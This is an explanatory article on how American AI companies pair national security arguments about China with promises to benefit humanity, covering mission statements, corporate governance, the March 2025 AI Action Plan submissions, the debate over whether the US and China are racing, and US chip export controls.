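# National security framing in AI companies' policy positions and their promise to benefit humanity

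## What AI companies have promised humanity

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, describes its task as bringing humanity safely into an era of transformative AI. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (December 2025) that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first". Much of American AI policy now involves the question of whether a company can keep both commitments, and which one takes priority when they conflict.

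The main American frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Most of them have stated in writing an aim that includes the whole world. Leading labs also ask the US government for policies that would keep the United States, or democracies generally, ahead of China, and they sell their models to the US military.

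### The mission texts

OpenAI has rewritten its promise most often. It was launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, and *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) said it wanted digital intelligence to develop "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any "need to generate financial return". The original press release, reproduced that day in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), also called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase from the company's site. The copy now on OpenAI's website omits "safely" and ends the sentence at "as possible", so the sentence no longer makes safety a limit on how widely OpenAI would spread the technology.

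In 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter that restated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For some years afterwards, OpenAI's official filings kept a longer mission statement that mentioned safety and disclaimed any need for profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings year by year and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, linked the loss of the safety language to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business.

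That reading is fair but incomplete, because the sentence OpenAI kept was already six years old. It repeats the Charter, where OpenAI next says that it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". So OpenAI cut safety from its formal statement but did not write a new mission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the same short wording in *Our principles* (April 2026).

Anthropic's wording is more guarded than OpenAI's, because it promises to act in a certain way for humanity's benefit rather than to ensure an outcome. According to its certificate of incorporation, the company's public benefit is that it will "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). Anthropic's 2026 filings for a stock market listing state a larger ambition, which is to "help bring humanity safely into an era" in which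 AI has a potentially decisive influence on human affairs. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the shortest statement that mentions humanity as a whole: "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

The other two labs, Meta and xAI, promise less. In a public letter in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which is a promise about who gets the product. Basis Point Insight's opinion piece *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* gives xAI's stated mission as to "understand the universe". That mission mentions no beneficiary, so it is hard to see what policy position could contradict it.

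### What OpenAI's Charter commits it to

One of two promises in the OpenAI Charter that bear on national rivalry is the line "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is legally obliged to act in another's interest, as a trustee is for the beneficiary of a trust. OpenAI applied the term to a duty owed to some eight billion people. It foresaw part of the difficulty, since it expected to need large resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit.

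OpenAI also promised in 2018 that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

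The passage sets no condition on where the rival is based, so on paper a Chinese laboratory could qualify and an American one could fail. But OpenAI is the judge of a rival's values and caution. If it regarded any laboratory under the Chinese Communist Party as misaligned by definition, it could keep to the letter of the promise without ever assisting one. Even so, a plan in which the runner-up drops out is hard to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead. OpenAI also argued for leading in the Charter, writing that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

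The promise still stands, at least formally. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, listed it and the rest of the Charter among the commitments that survived. The coalition listed the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once someone builds it as lost. Altman's 2026 principles, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI* calls OpenAI's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter, contain a looser statement. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The passage doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

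### Who can enforce a mission

A mission statement on a company's website is not legally binding. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus for investors, but the words had no legal force. Google DeepMind's mission has similarly little force because Alphabet, like Meta, is a conventional for-profit corporation. A mission gains legal force when a company writes it into its founding documents, and how much depends on who is allowed to complain to a court or regulator.

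OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity rests mainly on charity law. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the articles of incorporation of OpenAI's nonprofit define its charitable purpose as benefiting all humanity and exclude "the private gain of any person". The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, enforce that purpose on the public's behalf. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions, which California's attorney general set out in a signed memorandum. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit firm whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

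How much the Foundation's control means is disputed. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but missed the intent. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company. Its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's account of the restructuring presents this as an advantage, because a more successful company gives the nonprofit more money to give away, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. That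 is true, but it also gives the directors a constant reason to favour commercial success when it conflicts with the mission.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation with no charity above it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit stated in its certificate. The duty to balance them sets no order of priority. Under Delaware's corporation statute, only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Other people harmed by the company's conduct cannot sue under that rule.

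Public benefit corporation status does give directors some legal protection if they want to turn money down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer for the company, whatever they thought of him as a guardian of public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have had to consider more than the price. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly", which she says might happen because of competition from China, among other things.

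Anthropic has also designed a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in AI safety, public policy, social enterprise and national security. However, a special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other stockholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The company has also had to satisfy public investors since November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

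OpenAI and Anthropic both name humanity as the beneficiary, but very few people can hold either company to that promise. OpenAI answers to two elected American state officials. Anthropic answers to its trustees, its founders and its larger stockholders. Foreign governments and citizens have no formal role in either arrangement.

Legal scholars have mostly worried about financial pressure. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* applies to OpenAI the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's prediction of "amoral drift", in which market pressure and loose legal limits slowly destroy a company's social mission. As evidence, it cites how Microsoft and OpenAI's staff forced the nonprofit board to take Altman back after the board fired him. Lévesque compares the legal forms of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up settling conflicts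 in favour of financial interest. Appeals to national security complicate this picture because they let a firm claim to be serving the public while it pursues a contract or a favourable rule.

### Four meanings of "benefit humanity"

Even a willing court would struggle to interpret the phrase. Within days of OpenAI's launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* adds that experts disagree on whether speed or caution serves the public better, and that even a known public interest would be hard to turn into rules for running a company. The companies' own texts mix at least four ideas of what the phrase means.

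The broadest interpretation of benefiting humanity is total welfare, meaning that AI's gains, summed over everybody, exceed its losses. Altman's hope for "widespread flourishing" and for new science that raises the quality of life fits this interpretation. By this measure, AI could benefit humanity even if it left a great many people worse off, as long as others gained enough.

Access is a different standard, which depends on whether people everywhere can use the technology, regardless of the total benefit. The phrase "broadly and evenly distributed" in the 2015 announcement refers to access, as does Altman's wish to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

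A third reading is that AI should do no serious harm to any group. OpenAI comes close to this in its Charter, which commits it to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". But a use of AI can harm some people without harming humanity as a whole. A company could argue that a weapon AI helps to aim benefits humanity overall, even though it harms the people it hits.

Finally, the people AI affects might have a say in it. Altman wants key decisions to be made through "democratic processes and with egalitarian principles", not by AI labs alone. But if the labs hand those decisions to the US government, only American voters gain a say.

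The four meanings can conflict in practice. A rule that kept the best American models out of China would fail the access test for more than a billion people, none of whom would have had a vote on it. It might still raise total welfare, if its defenders are right that a lead for democracies makes the world safer. Altman acknowledges a smaller conflict of this kind when he says OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which means giving users less freedom in return for more protection. A company that says only that it benefits humanity can choose whichever meaning suits the policy it wants.

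### National security framing and the US government

National security framing means presenting an AI policy choice mainly as a matter of protecting a country from rivals or attack. The term describes how someone argues and leaves open whether the threat is real. A company can benefit from using this framing even when the threat is real.

OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) begins with the company's mission for all of humanity and soon afterwards calls frontier AI safety "a national security and public safety issue", because advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Protecting the nation and benefiting humanity are compatible aims when the danger is a weapon of this kind, but they come into tension when the danger is another country's success. An engineered disease would cross borders, so a test that stops a model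 from helping to make one protects foreigners as well as Americans. The same document suggests that policymakers begin to consider international governance bodies.

Several parts of the US government receive such arguments. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and helps write national AI plans. The Commerce Department decides which chips and other goods need an export licence, and it houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys AI systems and sets terms for their use. Congress can pass national laws and override state ones. Some states have acted before Congress, and OpenAI's agenda endorses frontier safety measures from California, New York and Illinois as models for an eventual federal framework.

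## How the national security argument is built

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how an ordinary policy question becomes a security question, a process they call securitisation. A speaker, usually one with some authority, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a state. The speaker then asks an audience to accept that the threat is real and therefore to allow an exceptional measure, one that the normal rules would forbid or normal debate would delay. For example, a government might persuade the public that an invasion threatens the state's survival and that elections must therefore be postponed.

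Buzan and his co-authors called talk of threats a "securitising move" and held that it succeeds only when the audience accepts it. The threat has to win enough support for an emergency measure to look legitimate, even if the government does not adopt one straight away. By this standard, a company that warns the White House about China has made a securitising move. The warning remains rhetoric if officials carry on as before, but the move has succeeded if they waive an environmental review because the company has persuaded them that the country cannot wait.

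The theory covers real threats as well as invented ones, but its founders thought a society is usually better off keeping an issue in ordinary politics, where opponents can question a measure's drawbacks. A later critic, Thierry Balzacq, objected that they said too little about who the audience is. His objection matters for AI because different measures have different audiences. The Commerce Department can tighten a chip rule on its own authority, but OpenAI acknowledges that overriding state laws takes an act of Congress, and the courts decide what existing copyright law allows.

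The White House, part of the audience for AI companies' national security argument, already treated AI as a security matter before it asked for their proposals. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, citing national security as one reason. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. Companies that replied only had to convince the White House that their preferred measures followed from its existing view of AI as a security matter.

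### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which countries hold power.
2. A hostile rival is close.
3. A lead for our side is better than the alternative.
4. Measure M protects that lead.
5. No other cost of M outweighs the protection.
6. Therefore the government should adopt M.

Someone can fully believe that China is a threat and still reject a measure proposed in response, because the measure might not help the US keep its lead or its drawbacks might be too great. Companies tend to focus on how important AI is and how close China is to catching up, which their audience already accepts.

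The claim that AI will decide national power comes in a strong and a weak form. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the strong form the "dominance doctrine" and reconstruct it in stages. In this account, AI systems become able to do most AI research. Progress then compounds, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as huge drone swarms, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It could then easily neutralise its opponents' defences and keep its position indefinitely. This reasoning assumes that the leader can control its AI.

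Amadori and colleagues describe two other schools of thought, which reject different parts of this account. Some experts expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state overpower the rest. They think a lead would bring money and perhaps some military advantage, but a country that came second would survive. Others expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI no matter who builds it, in which case winning offers no protection. The weak form of the power claim, that AI will matter to national strength as electricity or steel did, is much easier to believe, but it is a poor basis for emergency measures because a country has decades to respond to that kind of advantage.

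The claim that a lead for one's own side is better than the alternative is partly a moral claim, and the companies need it to reconcile a national policy with their promise to benefit humanity.

Some measures may protect a country's AI lead better than others. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) rejects three assumptions behind the case for removing safety rules in order to win: that a faster country gets a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that speed without safeguards makes the country safer. His objection to the first is the strongest, since AI capabilities spread quickly to competitors, but it applies only to measures that speed up a country's own companies. Chip controls are meant to slow the rival instead. Abiri also acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules slow innovation concerns environmental regulation. Clean-air standards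 may have helped carmakers innovate, but that doesn't show that a testing requirement would help an AI lab.

### The March 2025 submissions

The White House's request for comments, which closed on 15 March 2025, gave AI companies an occasion to use the argument. Several leading labs responded within days of each other. OpenAI and Google published their responses. Meta did not publicise its own, as Fortune (2025) noted, but gave a copy to the technology newsletter Platformer.

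OpenAI's submission, signed by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was the most openly anti-Chinese of the four. Lehane (2025) described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and called for American-led AI to prevail over the party's AI. He cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, as proof that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". On the last page he gave OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AI "benefits everyone", a few pages after proposing to bar China and a small group of countries aligned with it from "democratic AI systems".

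Anthropic (2025) was nearly as direct about China and ended with the hope that America "remains dominant over China and our other adversaries". But it gave equal weight to the danger that AI models might help people from any country make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government ready by then.

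Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, compared the main submissions and found concern about China in nearly all of them. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) shows little of this concern. It refers to a "global AI competition" and names China only in a passage on patents, which says that Chinese holders' share of American patents was growing. Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Open models, such as Meta's own Llama, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

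| Company | Threat named | Measure asked for | Likely commercial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | China benefits when US states burden American firms | Relief from state rules on frontier model security for firms that join a voluntary federal scheme | Lower compliance costs and less legal liability |
| OpenAI | Chinese developers train on any data they like | Protection for training on copyrighted work as fair use | Fewer lawsuits and licence fees |
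| OpenAI | Investment flows to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party | Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits | Cheaper capital and power |
| OpenAI | China sets ambitious targets for government use of AI | Quicker security approval and custom models for secret work | Government contracts |
| Anthropic | Models help make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks | Government capacity to test powerful models, foreign or domestic | An advantage over firms that test less |
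| Anthropic | Power shortages push developers into authoritarian countries | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster expansion |
| Anthropic | No specific rival; slow adoption across government | AI in every federal task that processes text, images, audio or video | A very large customer |
| Google | A global competition that America could lose | National law in place of state rules on frontier models | Lower compliance costs |
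| Google | Foreign owners of wrongly granted patents block American firms | Continued access to a cheap way of challenging patents | Fewer patent disputes |
| Google | Insecure older suppliers of government software | Open standards and several competing suppliers | A way into rivals' government accounts |
| Meta | Chinese models set the world's standard | No export controls on open models | Free distribution of Llama worldwide |
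| Meta | Losing the race with China | An executive order declaring AI training fair use | Protection from copyright suits |

The labs disagreed most where their businesses differ. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict exports of some model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. Meta, which gives its weights away, said such controls would let China win the AI race. Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls on chips, while Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, wanted "balanced" ones. Each company could cite American security to support its position, so a reader who accepts that the threat is real still does not know which policy to choose.

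### Which requests need the threat

Readers can test how much a company's policy request depends on the security argument by asking whether the request would still be justified if there were no rival country.

**State laws.** OpenAI and Google both wanted federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. One ordinary argument for it is that a company selling one model across the country would prefer one set of rules to fifty. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. Google relied mostly on this argument, which supports a strict national law as much as a lax one.

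Lehane asked for a looser arrangement, a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies share information with the government and in return get relief from state rules on frontier model security. In an interview reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he said part of the incentive ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". His case for replacing binding state rules with a voluntary scheme relied on the threat from China. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law helps China. The point about enforcement is plausible, but the argument includes no estimate of how long a state safety law would delay OpenAI. Without one, nobody can tell whether such a law would threaten the American lead.

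Fair use is the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. AI companies say it covers training a model on books, articles and images. Lehane called this "a matter of national security" and wrote that if Chinese developers have free access to data and Americans do not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google asked for the same legal freedom without mentioning China, arguing that it helps science and spares developers long negotiations with data owners.

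If judges agree that training is fair use, the companies can justify their request without invoking the threat from China. If judges disagree, the companies would be asking the government to put America's lead in AI above authors' rights, and they would need the threat to justify that. Even then, it would not fully support OpenAI's position. It would show that American developers need the data, but the government could give them access and still make them pay. Platformer called it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if its companies had to buy licences.

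Meta's version was the most exceptional in Buzan et al.'s sense, because an executive order would settle a question that was before the courts. Anthropic's submission made no copyright request, but the company belonged, with Google, Meta and OpenAI, to AI Progress (2025), a coalition that sent the White House its own comment on the importance of existing copyright law to AI. The omission from Anthropic's submission is therefore weak evidence of what the company wanted.

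Data centres need electricity regardless of competition with China. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and Lehane wrote that a new transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. Those facts are enough to support faster permits. Anthropic added that developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries that offer cheap power, where a foreign government could steal or seize their models. That risk is real, but it is an odd one to raise with the government because the companies themselves would be choosing to move.

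Some of OpenAI's energy requests do depend on the threat. Lehane suggested a "national security waiver" from the law that requires environmental reviews. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government prioritise chosen orders, to get turbines and transformers to data centres sooner. Neighbours would lose a review under the waiver, and prioritising these orders would make other buyers of the same equipment wait longer. OpenAI continued the theme after the Action Plan came out, telling the White House in October 2025 that "electricity is a strategic asset" (OpenAI, 2025).

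Anthropic's main request rests on the security risk that models could help people cause serious harm, rather than on the race. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that has since become CAISI, and to build the staff and secure computers needed to test powerful models. Part of its evidence was that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, though Anthropic did not think R1 itself had dangerous abilities.

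This argument doesn't depend on China developing AI, because an American model can also help a terrorist. Anthropic also said that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if the evidence showed critical risks. Such a requirement would burden Anthropic too, though less than a competitor with no testing programme, and that advantage is modest compared with an exemption from copyright claims.

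Google and OpenAI also wanted government testing, on terms that suited them. OpenAI tied it to relief from state laws. Google proposed that a company's home government test a model once and that other countries accept the result. This would make checks on dangerous models more consistent, but it would also let Google sell in foreign markets without further tests and leave other countries relying on the US government's judgement of American products.

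Most of the argument for government adoption of AI is ordinary salesmanship, and some of it is sensible. AI might well help the tax authority process returns or the veterans' department reduce its backlogs, and the case for either use doesn't depend on competition with a rival country. Lehane complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. He proposed a fast track whose criteria could include American incorporation, clearance to handle secret work and a model ranked in the top 20 on a recognised test. Those conditions would have suited OpenAI and kept out many smaller suppliers. The request for models trained on classified data does depend on national security because, as Lehane wrote, there may be no commercial market for them.

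Many of the requests also predated the threat. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before anyone had heard of it. Meta, though, had already made the security argument, and DeepSeek gave it a better example. Ten months before R1 came out, Meta (2024) told the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency that open models "will underpin" American security interests. Meta was still making the argument in July 2026, when it signed the chipmaker Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and others.

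DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was also OpenAI's commercial competitor. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2025) that bringing up Chinese models was a "competitive play" by OpenAI, which faced pressure from DeepSeek and other open models. OpenAI asked for bans on Chinese models in some settings, citing privacy and security. Users who switched from DeepSeek to ChatGPT because of a ban would become OpenAI's customers, and they would also be safer if OpenAI was right about the risks.

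### The Harvard analysis

Four companies are a small sample. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort all 10,068 comments that the White House published. They read 45 of them closely, including those from 16 large technology companies. The 16 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Musk's xAI.

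The model's task was to say what kind of organisation had sent each comment and to give it up to two of six "worldviews":

- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability
- open AI innovators, who want shared models and data
- safety advocates, who worry about catastrophic risks
- public interest advocates, who put rights and equity first
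- national security hawks, who see AI as a strategic asset

In a trial, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed on the kind of organisation about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper, refined its instructions and corrected some mistakes by hand. They excluded 485 comments as unserious or too vague, leaving 9,583. Of these, 9,318 came from a category they called civil society, which included private individuals, universities, trade associations and companies outside the technology sector.

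Carvão and colleagues found that industry agreed on American leadership and light regulation, but much less on other issues. They placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists, and described Microsoft and IBM as more willing to discuss trust and documentation. They classified Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national security hawk. They also counted Meta among the open innovators, and noted that it too presented openness as a geopolitical strength. They found that civil society groups mostly wanted enforceable rights, audits and room for states to experiment, and that these groups rejected national security as the main way to think about governing AI. The model detected only one worldview in 463 comments, and many of these commenters called AI theft or wanted its development stopped.

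The labels only weakly indicate how many people made a security argument. Gemini was instructed to classify a comment as hawkish if it stressed American AI leadership "in the context of international competition, strategic advantage, or national interest". A firm that wanted to outsell its foreign competitors in software could be labelled hawkish without mentioning an enemy. The instructions also listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, so the hawkish and accelerationist categories overlap on competition with China, where it would be useful to separate them.

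The close reading is more reliable, though it has some slips. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" the regime. The original submissions support the paper's broad finding that the companies shared a vocabulary of leadership and security and used it to argue for policies that in several cases contradict each other.

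### Is there a race?

All these arguments draw on the race claim, that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI capabilities first. American leaders treat it as obvious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Zuckerberg's call in August 2026 for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

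In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that the story of the United States and China racing to superintelligence is largely a Western one, and that there was little evidence of China's leaders pursuing that goal. Their public plans focused on using AI across the economy and depending less on foreign technology. He feared that Americans might make the story true by acting on it, because China would have good reason to start racing if it believed the United States was seeking permanent dominance.

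In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "plausible" that AI might at some point let the leading country hold its advantage indefinitely. But he mainly disputes the claim that China is already racing towards that point.

People who believe in the race can answer him by citing China's own documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed for China to reach a world-leading level and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is probably where Lehane got his date. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. Chinese companies have been more explicit than the state. Alibaba's chief executive, for example, has called AGI the company's primary objective.

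The Chinese military also buys AI. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 of the military's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems. It bought them for jobs like analysing intelligence, steering autonomous vehicles and predicting when equipment would fail. Chinese researchers have since used Meta's Llama to build military applications, which Platformer noted Meta's submission did not mention.

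This evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI and use it militarily, but not that it has a national drive to build superintelligence before the Americans do. Governments set goals like being world-leading by 2030 for many industries, and drones and maintenance software are ordinary military modernisation. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Their judgement is provisional, because a secret programme would leave few public traces.

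China could also catch up without its leaders intending to race, if its companies copy each American advance within months. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 and is based on votes by users of a website who chose the chatbot answer they preferred. It shows that by early 2025 users liked Chinese chatbots' answers almost as much as American ones, but it is weak evidence of research ability or military value.

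In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI made a broader estimate using an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Lehane was therefore right that the lead was not wide.

A lead of only seven months makes it easy to believe that the rival is close, but harder to show that the lead is worth protecting. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, arriving seven months earlier is worth little and certainly doesn't justify permanently losing a safety law. If AI soon begins to improve itself, as the dominance doctrine predicts, seven months could be decisive. The case for exceptional measures therefore depends heavily on this second forecast, which OpenAI never defends in its submission. Lehane wrote that the United States was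 approaching AGI and that progress speeds up as AI advances, but he did not explain how a lead of a few months would become a lasting one.

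## Chip exports and access from China

Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether it should sell China powerful chips. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported both positions in the week that Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang argued for continuing to sell some of these chips and warned that restrictions could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment for making them.

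### Why computing power matters

AI developers need chips both to train models and to serve them to users. Training sets a model's parameters through an enormous number of calculations, and serving, also called inference, takes more calculations each time somebody asks the model a question. Nvidia's chips suit both jobs because they perform many calculations at once. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), only a few companies can manufacture such chips, which also need specialised memory that is in short supply.

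A country without enough chips has to choose between training better models and serving the ones it has. Its researchers also can't run as many experiments, which slows their search for more efficient methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, predicts that this effect will grow as AI models do more of the research, because those models need chips too.

### What the United States allows

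Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. For chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides who needs a licence, based mainly on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. One of its measures, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The rules also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make with American technology.

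The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered certain model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again in July. That December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

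At the start of December 2026, these were the main rules:

- Nvidia may not sell China its most advanced chips, such as the Blackwell line.
- Companies can apply for a licence to sell China the H200 and similar chips. Officials judge each application separately, with conditions on security and on supply to American buyers.
- Exporters need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
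- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient qualifies as part of an American company.

The rules on data centres and on the five named countries took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent access in Malaysia to chips it could not buy at home. The data centre rule applies above a combined performance score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to get a licence.

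### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Chhabra told the Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China had plenty of talented researchers and had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. In his view, China lagged meaningfully only in computing power, which made chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

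He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American designers probably supplied about a hundred times as many. He cited congressional testimony by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. By May 2026 Anthropic thought the gap was widening. According to an analysis of company roadmaps that it cited, Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another study's estimate, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. The production figures exaggerate the difference between the two countries' labs, because Chinese labs also use American chips.

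Anthropic itself estimated that American models lead Chinese ones by "at least several months", a smaller lead than so wide a gap would suggest. It blames evasion, saying that Chinese labs smuggle American chips or use them in data centres abroad, and copy American models through distillation. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

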